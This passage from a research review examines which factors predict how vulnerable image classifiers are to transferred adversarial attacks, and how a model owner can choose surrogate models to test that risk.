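| Likeness to ImageNet | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Image width | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| At least 100 labels | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Of the three main predictors, whether a target model probably uses ImageNet weights fits the results best. With VGG-16, all three of this predictor's errors involve CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 model may be vulnerable because of its architecture, since *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* describes the CIFAR targets as VGG-like, or because it is fragile in general. Subtracting the damage from the gradient attack on VGG-16 as a rough baseline puts CIFAR-100 below birds, cars and aircraft, and the predictor then gets all 12 pairs right.

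It still doesn't explain the differences within each group. The four targets that probably started from random weights lost between 5.8% and 69.7% of their accuracy with VGG-16, so an owner who trained a network from scratch could not infer much about its safety. The loss also depends on the target network. Three networks were tested on each fine-grained dataset, and their average loss on cars with VGG-16 was 36.0%, slightly below the 38.8% on CIFAR-10.

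Similarity to ImageNet fails to predict vulnerability mainly because of STL-10. Without that dataset, it ranks all 11 remaining pairs correctly with DenseNet-169 and eight of them with VGG-16. The opposite ranking, a mistaken reading of the distance result, would get only six of the original 17 pairs right with DenseNet-169 and eight with VGG-16. Image width also fails on STL-10, whose images are three times as wide as CIFAR's but whose classifier lost much less accuracy.

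A perfect score is weak evidence with so few datasets. A predictor that picks three of the seven datasets at random has a 1 in 35 chance of picking the three with the largest losses. Trying several predictors and surrogates makes a lucky match more likely. The pairs that the weights predictor ranks are also not independent, because each one compares one of the same three datasets with one of the same four.

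More seriously, birds, cars and aircraft also share their image size, training method and target architectures. Predicting vulnerability from any of these would give the same 12 predictions as using inherited weights, so more datasets of the same kind would not separate the explanations. Researchers would need to test the same attack on combinations missing here, such as a large-image classifier trained from scratch or a digit classifier fine-tuned from ImageNet.

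### Testing with several surrogates

A model's owner needs only the attack's success rate over many images, and can measure it by attacking the model directly. An attacker without access to the model has a harder problem. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue that such an attacker cannot practically predict whether a given adversarial image will fool a specific unseen model. They conclude that transfer is a less serious threat from attackers for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences.

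The result depends on the surrogate model. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, a ResNet-50 car classifier kept 66.3% accuracy against the generator trained on VGG-19, but only 9.6% against the one trained on DenseNet-169. An owner who tested the classifier only against the VGG-19 generator would have badly underestimated the risk.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* measured this gap for 60 detectors and found that shared pre-training also increased transfer among them. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.2% for one attack and 19.5% for the other. It rose to 64.5% when the researchers counted an image as a success if any combination of attack and eligible surrogate fooled the target. Surrogates were ineligible if they had the target's exact architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. A real attacker would not know which combination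 to choose for each image, so 64.5% is closer to a worst-case estimate than to an expected success rate.

In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose choosing test surrogates by their CKA similarity to the target. They suggest including at least one very similar surrogate (above about 0.55) and one very different one (below about 0.35), and recommend five or more in total for better coverage. They did not test the proposal experimentally, and the thresholds come from Klause and Bunzel's 20 networks, whose similarities barely extend beyond that range. A classifier of X-rays or digits might have no public surrogate above 0.55. Varying the surrogates is still sensible, and the classifier's owner can do it without CKA by using networks with different architectures and pre-training. The owner can then compare each result with the effect of random noise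 of the same budget.
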